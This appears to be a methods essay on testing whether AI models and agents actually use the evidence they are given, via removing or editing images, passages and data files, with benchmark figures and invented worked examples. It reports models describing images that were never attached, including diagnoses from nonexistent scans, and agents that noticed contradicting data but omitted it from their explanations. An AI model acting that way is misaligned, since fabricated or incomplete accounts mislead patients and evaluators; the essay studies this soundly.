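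The exact figures depend on a reference that other language models helped to build. No case in that reference had enough evidence that a symptom was absent, partly because the rules require the interview to rule out every aspect of the symptom. A correct "no" therefore always counted as unsupported. But this does not explain the whole result, because 76.0% of the cases labelled as having the symptom also lacked sufficient evidence. People who labelled 120 of the cases agreed with the reference 76.5% of the time. When Xu and colleagues rescored the models with these labels, the average share of correct answers without support fell only from 81.8% to 79.1%.

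### A specification for one chest X-ray question

Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether a model can recognize pneumonia in a chest X-ray. In the first draft of a test question, the evaluator describes a 58-year-old with a fever and a productive cough, and asks whether the X-ray shows pneumonia, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lung or heart failure.

This draft has two faults. The fever and cough suggest pneumonia before the model looks at the image, so the evaluator changes the history to two days of breathlessness, which fits all four conditions. A model could also choose pneumonia because it saw no sign of the other three, without ever finding the pneumonia. The evaluator therefore adds a fifth option, "none of these". The specification might then look like this, with the medical details checked by a radiologist:

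| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model can recognize pneumonia in a chest X-ray. |
| Materials | One X-ray taken from the front, and the text "58 years old, breathless for two days". |
| Question | Which of these does the X-ray show: pneumonia, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lung, heart failure, or none of these? |
| Key | Pneumonia |
| Required evidence | A white patch in the lower right lung, where fluid has replaced the air. |
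| Acceptable routes | Seeing the patch directly, or noticing that it hides the edge of the diaphragm and then ruling out fluid around the lung. |
| Legitimate prior knowledge | What each condition looks like on an X-ray, and how common each one is when the image is ambiguous. |
| Shortcuts to test for | Choosing the most common condition, following a mark left by the scanner, or remembering the image from a public collection. |
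| Supported answer | Five radiologists read the X-ray without the history or the key. It supports pneumonia if at least four report the patch and no more than one reports signs of any other condition. Otherwise, the evaluator drops the item. |
| What should change the answer | A normal X-ray would support "none of these". Without an X-ray, no option has enough support. |

An evaluator could require all five instead of four out of five, but should set the threshold before the radiologists read the X-ray.

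The evaluator can apply the three questions to a model's explanation. If the model writes that the lower right lung is white and the edge of the diaphragm has disappeared, with no sign of fluid around the lung, it has described an acceptable route. If it writes that pneumonia is a common cause of breathlessness at 58, it has used a general fact in place of the X-ray and has not ruled out the other options. A harder case is a model that writes that the heart is a normal size and there is no air or fluid around the lung, so the answer must be pneumonia. This model used the X-ray, but its description would fit a healthy patient equally well. It has not ruled out "none of these", so the evaluator should count its explanation as a shortcut.

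## Removing the required evidence

Once an evaluator has listed the evidence each item requires, the simplest way to check whether a model needs it is to remove it. In an evidence-removal test, the evaluator runs the model on the complete items, deletes only the required evidence, and runs the model again. For the chest X-ray question in the last section, this means deleting the X-ray but keeping the patient's age, the breathlessness and the five options. Over a set of such items, a model that needed the X-rays should do no better than chance without them, or should reply that it cannot answer.

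### Choosing the baseline

The chance rate often differs from one divided by the number of options. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) used a set of chest X-ray questions on which answering "no" every time scores 52.0%. A language model that cannot take images scored 55.3%, which is about 3 points above always answering "no" and about 5 points above a coin flip.

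Habits can also push a model below chance. In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), two small models scored 21.9% on four-option medical questions without the images, apparently because they fell back on one answer position. On the CT and MRI questions of *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), Google's small medical model MedGemma-4B almost always chose "no pathology seen" when the image was removed, so it was right about nearly all the healthy patients and wrong about nearly all the others. Overall accuracy without images was close to chance on that benchmark, so medical image questions can be written so that the text does not give away the answer. An evaluator can catch such habits by comparing the model's score with the best score possible from always giving the same answer, and by calculating accuracy separately for each correct answer.

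To compare benchmarks with different chance rates, *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) subtracts chance from both scores:

Share retained = (accuracy without the evidence − chance) / (accuracy with the evidence − chance)

The correction can change the result substantially. Without images, a model with 3 billion parameters kept 83% of its raw accuracy on the BLINK benchmark and 85% on MathVerse. After the correction, these figures fell to 27% and 66%. On BLINK, the two ratios imply that the model's accuracy was only about 1.3 times the chance rate even with the images, so most of the accuracy it kept was due to chance. The formula is meaningless for a model that does not beat chance when it has the evidence.

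### From single sentences to exam options

Evidence-removal tests also work on items made only of text. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) compares his test of exam questions to 2018 work by Gururangan and colleagues and by Poliak and colleagues on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In that work, models could exploit signals in the second sentence without access to the first. For example, if people often use the word "nobody" when they write sentences contradicting a description, a program can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever that word appears, even without the first sentence.

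In 2024 Balepur and colleagues gave models the answer options from multiple-choice questions without the questions themselves. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the models did better than always choosing the most common answer would have. The team found no evidence that memorized questions explained this.

Ovcharov's own test used 11,990 questions from the exam for candidates to Ukraine's appeal courts. Ovcharov gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four answer options for each question, in eight random orders, and it picked the right one 38.3% of the time. Reordering the options helps distinguish luck from a more stable pattern. Random guessing would be right in all eight orders on an average of about 0.2 items, while Haiku was right in all eight on 1,419. Reordering also exposes a model's preference for certain answer positions. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 29.2% on part of the same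 exam without the questions, above the 25% expected from guessing, but it answered A on 92% of items, and A was the most common correct answer.

### Medical questions without their images

The Microsoft team whose clinicians rated medical benchmarks also ran a series of stress tests on several models. In the first, the team removed the images from 1,141 questions published by the medical journal JAMA and 743 published by the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

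| Model | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 80.9 | 67.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 | 74.9 | 80.0 | 65.0 |
| o3 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 80.9 | 67.0 |
| o4-mini | 80.5 | 78.4 | 75.9 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 37.3 |

The small drops on JAMA are due more to the questions than to the models. The clinicians had judged that a reader could answer most of them from the text, so a good doctor's accuracy might hardly fall either.

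For the second test, the team therefore used only 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed require the image. Random guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.28% with the image and 37.71% without it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 also scored 37% to 38% without it. Without the image, GPT-5 answered 66 questions correctly, compared with about 35 expected from guessing. Part of this excess probably came from the answer options, since GPT-5's text-only score fell to chance when the team replaced the incorrect options.

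GPT-4o scored 46.3% with the images and 3.4% without them. The second score is far below chance because GPT-4o usually declined to answer, which is the right response to a question about a missing image but counts as an error when only accuracy is measured. Evaluators should count refusals separately from wrong answers. Otherwise, a large drop in accuracy could mean either that the model needed the image or only that it declined to answer because the image was missing.

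These models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones show the same pattern. On 300 six-option questions about cell biology in *OmniVCBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.3% with the images and 34.7% without, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Two much weaker models scored 13.7% without the images. A stronger model may be able to answer more questions from the text alone, so a benchmark that seemed to require images when its authors tested it may not require them for later models.

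### Matching the answers item by item

GPT-5 answered 116 of the 175 questions correctly with the image (66.28%) and 66 without it (37.71%). Therefore, at most 66 of the 116 correct answers, or 57%, did not need the image. The share could be lower, because GPT-5 may have answered some of those 66 questions incorrectly when it had the image.

Of the 175 questions, 116 are in one set and 66 are in the other, so the two sets share at least 116 + 66 − 175 = 7 questions and at most 66.

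| Outcome | Least overlap | Most overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the image | 7 | 66 |
| Right only with the image | 109 | 50 |
| Right only without the image | 59 | 0 |
| Wrong both times | 0 | 59 |

The totals show only that between 6% (7 / 116) and 57% (66 / 116) of the questions GPT-5 answers correctly with the image are ones it also answers correctly without it. The lower figure is implausible, since it would mean that seeing the image made GPT-5 miss 59 questions it could otherwise answer. To find the actual share, an evaluator has to match the answers item by item.

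Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JMed48k*, removed the images from 2,579 questions on Japan's licensing exams for 11 health professions. For each of 20 models, they sorted every question into one of the four outcomes in the table. Removing the images lowered commercial models' scores by an average of 5.7 points on the physicians' exam and 39.8 points on the public health nurses' exam, so a result on one profession's exam doesn't reliably predict the result on another's.

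Many of the correct answers from models specialized in medicine stayed correct when the images were removed. Xun and colleagues take this as a sign that these models make limited use of the images. However, five of the eight models scored below 30% with the images, so their accuracy could not fall far, and some of the answers that stayed correct may have been lucky guesses both times.

Even when the items are matched, a model that guesses on five-option questions without the image will be right one time in five, and each lucky answer is counted as one for which it did not need the image. Answers also vary between runs. Running the complete items twice shows how often answers change when nothing else has. Repeating the run without the image, with the options in a new order each time, shows which correct answers are stable.

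Even if a model answers correctly every time the image is removed, it may still have used the image when it had one, because it may have had more than one sufficient basis for the answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026), which studies answers that only appear to rest on an image, treats the comparison of runs with and without the image as a proxy for image use, because the output alone does not show whether a model used the image. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) found that a model trained on sentence pairs like those of the 2018 tests had learned to use the first sentence, even though the second gave away the answer. When they edited the first sentence, the model could still respond to the change.

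### Descriptions of images that were never there

Models do not always tell the user that an image is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about pictures without attaching the pictures. Every leading model they tested confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro claimed to read a Texas licence plate and to count exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked to name the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models.

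Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage. In medicine, the mirages tended to describe disease. In an experiment whose prompts falsely stated that an image was attached, Gemini 3 Pro often diagnosed serious conditions, including heart attacks and melanoma, from nonexistent scans and photographs. If an upload fails, a patient could receive a diagnosis based on no image. A reasoning trace can also contain a detailed description of an image the model never received, so such a description does not show evaluators that the model used an image.

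Four models then took six well-known benchmarks with and without the images or videos. On average, they kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without them. This is a raw ratio, and one of the six benchmarks consists of yes/no questions, where a coin flip would keep more than half of any score. For three of the models and three of the benchmarks, the paper gives enough numbers to correct for chance. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 five-option medical questions, the correction gives:

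| Model | With images | Without | Raw share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

Half or more is still a lot for a test of reading medical images, but the corrected figures are smaller than the headline figure and differ by a factor of two between models. Asadi and colleagues also state that accuracy without images was always greater than the accuracy the images added. The counts they report for Gemini 3 Pro contradict this. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them. On a microscopy benchmark, the images also added more accuracy than the model had without them.

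ReXVQA is a large benchmark of chest X-ray questions. The researchers trained a language model with 3 billion parameters, which cannot process images, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions with the X-rays removed. On test questions it had not seen, it beat every leading model in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that many of ReXVQA's answers can be predicted from the questions and options alone. The leading models and the radiologists had not had this training, so the result doesn't show that the leading models use the same clues. Still, a high score on ReXVQA is poor evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

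How the evaluator removes the image also affects the result. Asadi and colleagues compared silent removal, where the prompt still refers to an image, with a prompt telling the model that the image was missing and asking for its best guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks with the second prompt. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it scored higher with silent removal in 23 subjects, lower in 5 and the same in 2.

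They suggest that a model uses hidden patterns in the benchmark when it assumes it has an image, but not when it is trying to guess. Simpler explanations are possible, because the added sentences also asked the model to write out its reason, and a model that knows the image is missing may just become more cautious. The experiment covered only GPT-5.1, and the team calls its explanation of the mechanism inferential. Whatever the cause, benchmark designers who screen their questions by asking a model to guess will miss some that it can answer without the image. Silently removing the image is the better screen for most models, but if a model refuses to answer, as GPT-4o did, telling it to guess may be the only way to find out what it can answer from the text alone.

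### Cleaning a benchmark

One remedy is to drop the items that a model can answer without the evidence. Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, which runs every model in a comparison without the images and removes each question that any model gets right. With three models, it removed about three-quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks.

Many of those questions may have gone by luck. If *n* models guess independently on questions with *m* options, the share that at least one of them gets right is 1 − (1 − 1/*m*)ⁿ. Four models guessing on four-option questions would remove 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, of a benchmark that gave nothing away. For the three models that Asadi and colleagues used, the figures are:

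| Benchmark | Options | Removed by three random guessers | Removed by B-Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 4 | 58% | 75% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 5 | 49% | 74% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 5 | 49% | 77% |

Each of the three models scored above chance without the images, so they were not guessing at random. If the wording of certain questions revealed the answer, the models should tend to get the same ones right, but on MicroVQA they showed little of this tendency. B-Clean removed 77% of the questions, close to the 79% it would have removed, given the models' separate scores, if each model's successes had been unrelated to the others'.

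B-Clean also removes some questions that a model gets right only with the image. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions correctly with the images and 456 without them. B-Clean kept 240 questions, and GPT-5.1 got about 37 of those right with the images, so about 604 of its correct answers were on questions that B-Clean removed. It could have answered at most 456 of these correctly without the image, so on at least 148 removed questions it was right with the image and wrong without it. B-Clean removed those questions because another model had picked the right option without the image.

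For the same reason, a score on the cleaned set is hard to interpret. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below chance, but the method had kept only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image. Asadi and colleagues warn against reading these scores as absolute measures and offer the method only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. Even those comparisons can depend on a few questions. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two benchmarks after cleaning, by margins of about ten questions in 514 and five in 428. Gemini 3 Pro led on all three benchmarks before and after cleaning.

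Ovcharov's filter is less affected by lucky guesses. It dropped a question from the Ukrainian exam only if Haiku chose the right option in at least five of the eight option orders, which a random guesser would do on 2.7% of items. From the options alone, Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 questions, slightly below chance, while GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5%. Screening with one model may therefore leave questions that a stronger model can answer from the options alone, so an evaluator has to repeat the screening for each new model.

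The result also depends on the rule for counting an item. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared the results of three models on MMStar, a general benchmark of image questions. It found that 22.5% of the questions depended on the image under an all-or-none rule, but 54.8% did under a rule that required at least two models to be right with the image and at most one to be right without it. Keeping every item and publishing the four matched outcomes is usually safer, because readers can then apply their own rule.

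### Removing one step at a time

Removing a whole image tests whether a model needs any of it. When a question takes several steps, an evaluator can test whether the model needs the evidence for each step. Suppose the question is which museum displays the manuscript written by Evan Hale's son. One passage names the son, another identifies his manuscript, and a third gives the museum where it is displayed. Without the first passage, nobody should be able to tell whose manuscript to look for.

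In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran this test on five benchmarks of such questions, with three models from DeepSeek, Google and Alibaba. They took the questions that a model answered correctly with all the passages, then deleted the evidence for one step at a time and asked again. Their behavioral necessity rate is the share of deletions that led to a wrong answer, averaged over questions. A three-step question where only one deletion makes the model fail contributes one-third. As a control, they deleted a similar amount of background text to check whether the models would fail after any deletion.

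| Benchmark | Necessity rate | Accuracy with all passages | Change without one step | Change without some background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6% | 81.2% | −11.5 points | +0.3 points |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0% | 88.6% | −14.1 points | +0.5 points |
| MuSiQue | 27.4% | 87.4% | −22.0 points | −0.1 points |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5% | 63.8% | −27.5 points | −3.9 points |
| Plausible Distractors | 48.9% | 87.8% | −43.0 points | −1.4 points |

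On the first three, which are standard benchmarks, the models still gave the right answer after 73% to 83% of the deletions. The other two contain false trails meant to stop models from taking shortcuts, and on these they still answered correctly a little more than half the time. Deleting background text made little difference, so the drop in correct answers came from the missing evidence.

A model can answer correctly despite a missing step if it learned the fact in training or if another passage contains it. It can also guess correctly if the remaining passages mention only one museum. Tao and colleagues tried to prevent this by rebuilding 790 MuSiQue questions. They replaced real people and places with invented ones, split some facts across several sentences, and added complete chains of facts leading to wrong answers. In the museum example, Evan's nephew also wrote a manuscript, which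 is in a different museum. The necessity rate rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, while the models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% of the complete questions correctly.

A smaller experiment with 73 questions gives some indication of what caused the difference. The average rate was 23.3% for the original questions and 57.9% with invented names and rewritten facts. It reached 85% to 87% when the researchers added one type of false trail and 91.3% with both types. Memory probably accounts for much of the first increase, though the rewriting changed more than the names. The increase from adding false trails suggests that models had often succeeded because the text contained no competing answers.

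Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate measures whether a correct answer survives a deletion, not whether the model used the deleted step when it was there. Most of their figures also come from one run per condition. Still, a low rate on an old benchmark shows that a correct answer there is weak evidence that a model combined the facts it was supposed to combine.

### When a model succeeds or fails without the evidence

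Critics of these tests object that a model shown only part of an item can answer correctly without relying on a trick. Suppose a model sees only the options "mercury, iron, gold, copper". It might reason that mercury is the odd one out, guess that the question asks which metal is liquid at room temperature, and be right. Doing so takes knowledge of chemistry and a sound inference about how people write questions.

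The Ukrainian exam has real cases of this. One question asks what a child under 14 may legally do alone. The correct option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one is "perform various everyday transactions". Without reading the question, someone who knows the civil code can tell that "various" is not the law's wording. Ovcharov found that choosing answers by searching Ukrainian legislation for the options did worse than guessing, so the models were not just matching quotations. He thinks they recognize which option is plausible as law.

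A judge needs some of that knowledge, so the result doesn't count against the claim that the model knows Ukrainian law. It does undermine the claim that the model can apply the law to the question it is given. Whether this problem can arise depends on the format of the options. In Ovcharov's test on LEXam, another legal exam, the options were pointers such as "i and iii" to statements in the question, and models that saw only the options scored at chance.

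Failure without the evidence is just as easy to misread. Feng and colleagues argued in 2019 that a benchmark can contain shortcuts even when models fail on partial input, because some shortcuts are visible only in the complete item. For example, a program might judge that one sentence follows from another whenever they share most of their words. It would drop to chance if given only the second sentence, because it would have nothing to compare, but so would a program that understood both sentences.

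Deleting an image has the same weakness, because it deletes any shortcut the image contains. A model that diagnoses pneumonia from a mark left by the scanner will fail without the X-ray, and so will a model that recognizes the white patch in the lung. To tell the two models apart by removal, an evaluator would have to cover the mark in one copy of the image and the patch in another.

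## Changing the evidence so that the right answer changes

Removing evidence tests whether a model can answer without it. To find out whether the model follows the evidence or a shortcut when the two disagree, an evaluator has to edit the evidence so that it supports a different answer. A model that relies on the evidence will change its answer, while a model that relies on a shortcut will usually keep the old one. The edit has to leave the shortcut in place, so an evaluator who replaces a whole X-ray should choose a new one with the same scanner mark.

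### Three kinds of edit

An edit that makes the materials support a different answer is a *flip*. A *withdrawal* removes sufficient support for any answer, and a *null edit* changes the materials but leaves the supported answer as it was. For the chest X-ray question specified earlier, the versions might be:

| Version | What the model receives | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | An X-ray with a white patch in the lower right lung | Pneumonia |
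| Null edit | The same X-ray, slightly brighter | Pneumonia |
| Withdrawal | No X-ray | The evidence is insufficient |
| Flip | A normal X-ray of a similar patient from the same scanner | None of these |

The null edit provides a baseline, because answers can also change between runs when the evidence stays the same.

The evaluator also has to check every edited version. An edit is useless if the materials still support the old answer or now support two answers equally. For the X-ray, the same panel of radiologists could read the replacement without knowing its purpose. For a data file, the evaluator can repeat the calculation that established the original answer, using the edited data.

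Researchers have paired texts with edited versions since at least 2019, when Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton published work on counterfactually augmented data. To create this data, people revise a text just enough to change its correct label. In 2020 Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, which pair a test item with slightly altered versions that usually have a different correct answer. Zhang and Li apply this approach to agents that analyse scientific data. They edit the raw files and confirm by calculation what each version supports, so they know the correct response to every edit.

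### Evidence-grounded accuracy

To score an agent on these versions, Zhang and Li define *evidence-grounded accuracy*. Let *E* be the original data, *W* the data after withdrawal and *F* the data after the flip. Let *a*(*E*) be the answer the agent gives on *E*, *c*\* the key, and *c*′ the answer that the flipped data support. Evidence-grounded accuracy is the share of runs that meet all three of these conditions:

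- *a*(*E*) = *c*\*
- *a*(*W*) ≠ *a*(*E*), or the agent states that *W* does not support an answer
- *a*(*F*) = *c*′

A strict variant accepts only the explicit statement in the second condition. Neither variant includes the null edit, which the evaluator reports separately.

For example, suppose a file contains January temperatures for Cairo, Oslo, Moscow and Helsinki, and the question is which city was warmest. The key is Cairo. The withdrawal deletes Cairo's readings, and the flip swaps them with Oslo's. Eight invented runs might go like this:

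| Run | Original | Cairo deleted | Cairo and Oslo swapped | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cairo | Cairo, but "data insufficient" | Oslo | Derived |
| 2 | Cairo | Moscow | Oslo | Derived |
| 3 | Cairo | Cairo | Oslo | Eliminated |
| 4 | Cairo | Cairo | Cairo | Recalled |
| 5 | Cairo | Cairo | Cairo | Recalled |
| 6 | Cairo | Cairo, but "data insufficient" | Cairo | Reacts to withdrawal only |
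| 7 | Cairo | Cairo | Moscow | Other |
| 8 | Moscow | Moscow | Oslo | Wrong on the original |

Accuracy is 7/8, or 87.5%. Only runs 1 and 2 meet all three conditions, so evidence-grounded accuracy is 2/8, or 25%. Under the strict variant it is 1/8, because run 2 switched to Moscow without mentioning that anything was missing. The flip changed the answer to Oslo in four runs, including run 8, which earns no credit because its original answer was wrong.

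Of the seven correct answers, two are classed as derived, one as eliminated, two as recalled, one as reacting only to the withdrawal, and one as other. In run 3, the model may have seen that the other three cities were below freezing and chosen Cairo by elimination. In runs 4 and 5, it probably knew that Cairo is warm. These names describe behaviour that fits an explanation, and the table does not show how the model reasoned in any run.

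A model that guesses at random among four options would meet the three conditions in 1/4 × 3/4 × 1/4 of cases, or about 5%. Its strict score would be zero, since it never reports missing evidence.

### Eighteen questions about single cells

Zhang and Li applied this measure to the 18 BAISBench questions that a calculation on the supplied data could answer. Six asked which gene marks a type of cell. The others asked where a gene is active, how common different cells are, or how cells or genes differ between conditions.

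For the null edits, they shuffled the order of cells and genes and renamed the samples. The other edits depended on the question. For a question about which cells in the retina express the gene for rhodopsin, a light-sensitive protein, the withdrawal deleted the gene, and the flip moved its activity from the rod cells to the cone cells. For a question about which gene becomes more active in deep tooth decay, the withdrawal removed every cell from the decayed teeth, and the flip swapped the measurements for two genes. For some questions about how common different cell types are, the withdrawal evened out the cell counts, and the flip removed many cells of the most common type.

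Five agents, each built on a different model, ran three times on each version. A sixth agent, Biomni, ran once on each version using one of those five models. None had web access. Each agent gave an answer, its confidence, and a judgment of whether the data supported the answer. The researchers also ran the five models with only the question and some background. All the figures below are percentages.

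| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Reported missing evidence after withdrawal | Followed the flip | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 41 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 31 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 31 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 81 | 31 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94 | 80 | 37 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni with Sonnet 5 | 100 | not run | 28 | 67 | 39 |

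On average, the three Claude agents were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% without it, but their evidence-grounded accuracy was only 41%. Chance does not explain the gap, because the agents gave the same answer 98% of the time both after a null edit and when the researchers reran the original.

After withdrawal, the Claude agents still earned 77% of the available credit when graded against the original key. They said in only 35% of runs that the question could not be answered from the data, and in 84% of those runs they gave the original key's answer anyway. After a flip, they switched to the newly supported answer in 61% of runs and kept the old one in 30%. In the rest, they chose something else or gave no answer.

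Fewer than half of the correct answers followed the derived pattern. About a fifth followed the elimination pattern, and a similar share followed the recall pattern. On the question about endothelial cells, three of the sixteen correct answers followed the derived pattern, two the elimination pattern and eleven the recall pattern, so evidence-grounded accuracy was 3/16, or 19%.

An agent can use the data to eliminate wrong answers. If it measures three genes, finds that none fits and picks the fourth, its answer depends partly on those three measurements. That answer gets no credit under evidence-grounded accuracy, because the benchmark is meant to show that the agent found the evidence *for* its answer. The share of flips followed, which was 61% for the Claude agents, is the better measure for an evaluator who only wants to know whether new data can change an agent's conclusion.

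Haiku was the least accurate agent but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead came from runs in which it changed its answer after evidence was withdrawn but didn't report that evidence was missing, as in run 2 of the invented example. The strict variant lowered every agent's score to between 17% and 28%. With 18 questions, the ranking is also uncertain, though the low scores across all six agents are better established. The 95% interval for the share of flips followed ran from 52% to 91% for Haiku and from 39% to 80% for Opus 5.5.

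### Why the agents kept their answers

An agent might fail to follow a flip because it can't do the analysis or because it already has an answer. To tell these explanations apart, Zhang and Li took ten questions that named genes and replaced every gene name with a meaningless code in both the files and the text, leaving the measurements unchanged. The figures below are averages for the Claude agents.

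| Result on the ten questions | Gene names shown | Gene names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Credit kept after withdrawal | 79% | 52% |
| Followed the flip | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

With the names hidden, the agents were almost as accurate and followed nearly every flip, so they could evidently do the analysis. The GPT agents changed in the same way. The models could still answer one question without the data because they recognized the study from its background description, but the increase in how often the agents followed flips was just as large without that question.

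Withdrawal improved less because agents could still answer by elimination. When the researchers deleted the gene in question, agents checked the three remaining codes, saw that none fitted and chose the fourth. They often said they had done this.

With the names shown, the Claude agents followed 62% of flips when their answer without data had been correct and 57% when it had not. This fits less neatly with the idea that prior knowledge holds an agent to its answer, because agents should then follow fewer flips on questions they can answer without data. Hiding the names tests this idea more directly because it compares the same questions with and without that knowledge, although it also removes other clues that names provide.

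Four synthetic genetics problems tested agents on data they could have known little about beforehand. In one, agents had to estimate how much the strength of contact between two stretches of DNA differed between patients and controls. Swapping the two groups changes the correct answer from 2.40 to −2.40. Opus 5.5 estimated 1.87 on the original data and −1.87 after the swap. Its estimate changed sign as it should have, but both estimates were too far from the correct answers to pass.

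For such problems, Zhang and Li compare the agent's answer on the flipped data with the answer implied by its original one. The Claude agents gave the implied answer 53% of the time, while two runs on identical data agreed 47% of the time. Ordinary variation between runs could therefore explain most of their apparent failures to follow these flips. An evaluator who counted only exact answers would have mistaken poor estimates for a failure to use the data.

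### Allowing the agent to say that the data are insufficient

The answer format caused part of the problem after Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence. When they deleted the gene TMPRSS2 from every file supplied for one question, Sonnet 5 reported that the gene was absent and described its answer as a low-confidence extrapolation. It still had to choose one of the options, and it chose the correct one from the answer key. When the researchers added an option for insufficient data, it chose that instead.

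They repeated the experiment on all 18 questions with the three Claude models. No agent chose the new option on the original data, so offering it did not reduce accuracy.

| Version | Chose "insufficient data" | Credit for the old answer without the option | Credit with the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | 57% | 77% | 31% |
| Flip | 6% | 30% | 21% |

Giving the agent the option to decline to answer more than halved the credit after evidence was withdrawn, so evaluators should include this option whenever they withdraw evidence. It reduced the credit much less after evidence was flipped. That is partly appropriate, because flipped data do support an answer. But an agent that had kept the old answer often still kept it when it could have declined.

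### When it is reasonable to distrust the data

With the rhodopsin data flipped, Sonnet 5 found about 70 times as much activity in cones as in rods. It concluded that the column "looks mis-annotated" and answered rods, citing known biology. A specialist might do the same, since rhodopsin is the characteristic protein of rods. Under the flip condition, that specialist would count as failing to use the evidence.

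Bayes' rule shows why distrusting the data can be right. Suppose a biologist thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone mislabelled this column, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that rhodopsin really is more active in cones. Either would explain the surprising measurement. The odds are therefore 100 to 1 in favour of a labelling error, and the biologist should go on believing that rods produce rhodopsin. The right answer also depends on the question. "Rods" is still the best answer to where rhodopsin is active in the retina, but "cones" is the answer to where the gene is most active *in this file*.

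Zhang and Li accept that a scientist might distrust such data, but give two reasons to doubt that this explains their results. First, most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. A careful scientist who rejects a measurement normally explains why, so this silence is evidence against deliberate distrust. Yet only 13% of the runs that kept the old answer reported that the data fully supported it, compared with 84% of the runs that followed the flip, so many agents apparently noticed a problem and left it out of their explanation.

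Their second reason is that agents followed only 67% of flips that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of different cells, which is little more than the 61% for all flips. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the 67% is an average over seven questions about cell numbers and proportions, and the results varied widely. The agents followed every flip on four questions, 67% on a fifth and none on the other two. One of those two allowed a second defensible analysis, so keeping the old answer may have been legitimate. The flip for the other removed three whole types of immune cell, which may not have looked ordinary. Leaving out the two questions that allowed a second defensible analysis raises the average to 80%.

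The results for individual questions are better evidence against this objection. If agents rejected data because it contradicted settled biology, they should have done so most often where the biology is best established. Yet they followed 56% of the rhodopsin flips and only 11% and 22% of the flips on the two questions about how genes respond to disease or mutation, where textbook knowledge is usually less certain. This is only suggestive because there were so few questions, and swapping two genes may have left other oddities in those files.

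Hiding gene names does not distinguish between the two explanations. An agent that cannot tell which gene is rhodopsin loses both its remembered answer and its reason to suspect an error, so either explanation predicts that it will follow the flipped data. The option to report insufficient data is more informative, because an agent that distrusted the file could have chosen it to avoid endorsing either answer. Agents did so in only 6% of flip runs. Still, an agent that is sure of the biology and sure the file is wrong might reasonably keep its answer.

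The objection therefore succeeds against using a low score as proof that an agent reasons badly, because keeping an answer can be sensible. But correct answers on the benchmark were supposed to show that the agent had analyzed the supplied data. If the agent would have given the same answer whichever way the data came out, its accuracy is not evidence of that analysis, however reasonable the agent was. To judge the agent's conduct as well, an evaluator can separately count the runs in which the agent keeps the old answer and reports the conflict, and can choose flips that a specialist would find believable.

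### Conflicting documents

A test can also treat reporting a conflict as the correct response. In *EviScope*, Deswal (2026) took 40 questions from a public reading test and gave models four versions of the documents for each. In one version, the supporting passage gives 2008 as the year of the Sichuan earthquake.

| Version | Documents | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | The supporting passage | Answer 2008 and cite the passage |
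| Noisy | The same passage among unrelated ones | Answer 2008 and cite the passage |
| Insufficient | Only unrelated passages | Decline to answer |
| Conflicting | The supporting passage and one that says 2010 | Report the conflict |

The noisy version is a null edit and the insufficient version is a withdrawal. Unlike a flip, the conflicting version keeps the original evidence, so neither year is clearly right. Two outside annotators who did not know the intended labels agreed with each other on the correct response for 99.4% of the 160 versions.

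A model passes a question only if it responds correctly to all four versions. Deswal tested each model with two prompts, a plain one and one with an instruction to decide first whether the evidence was sufficient, insufficient or conflicting.

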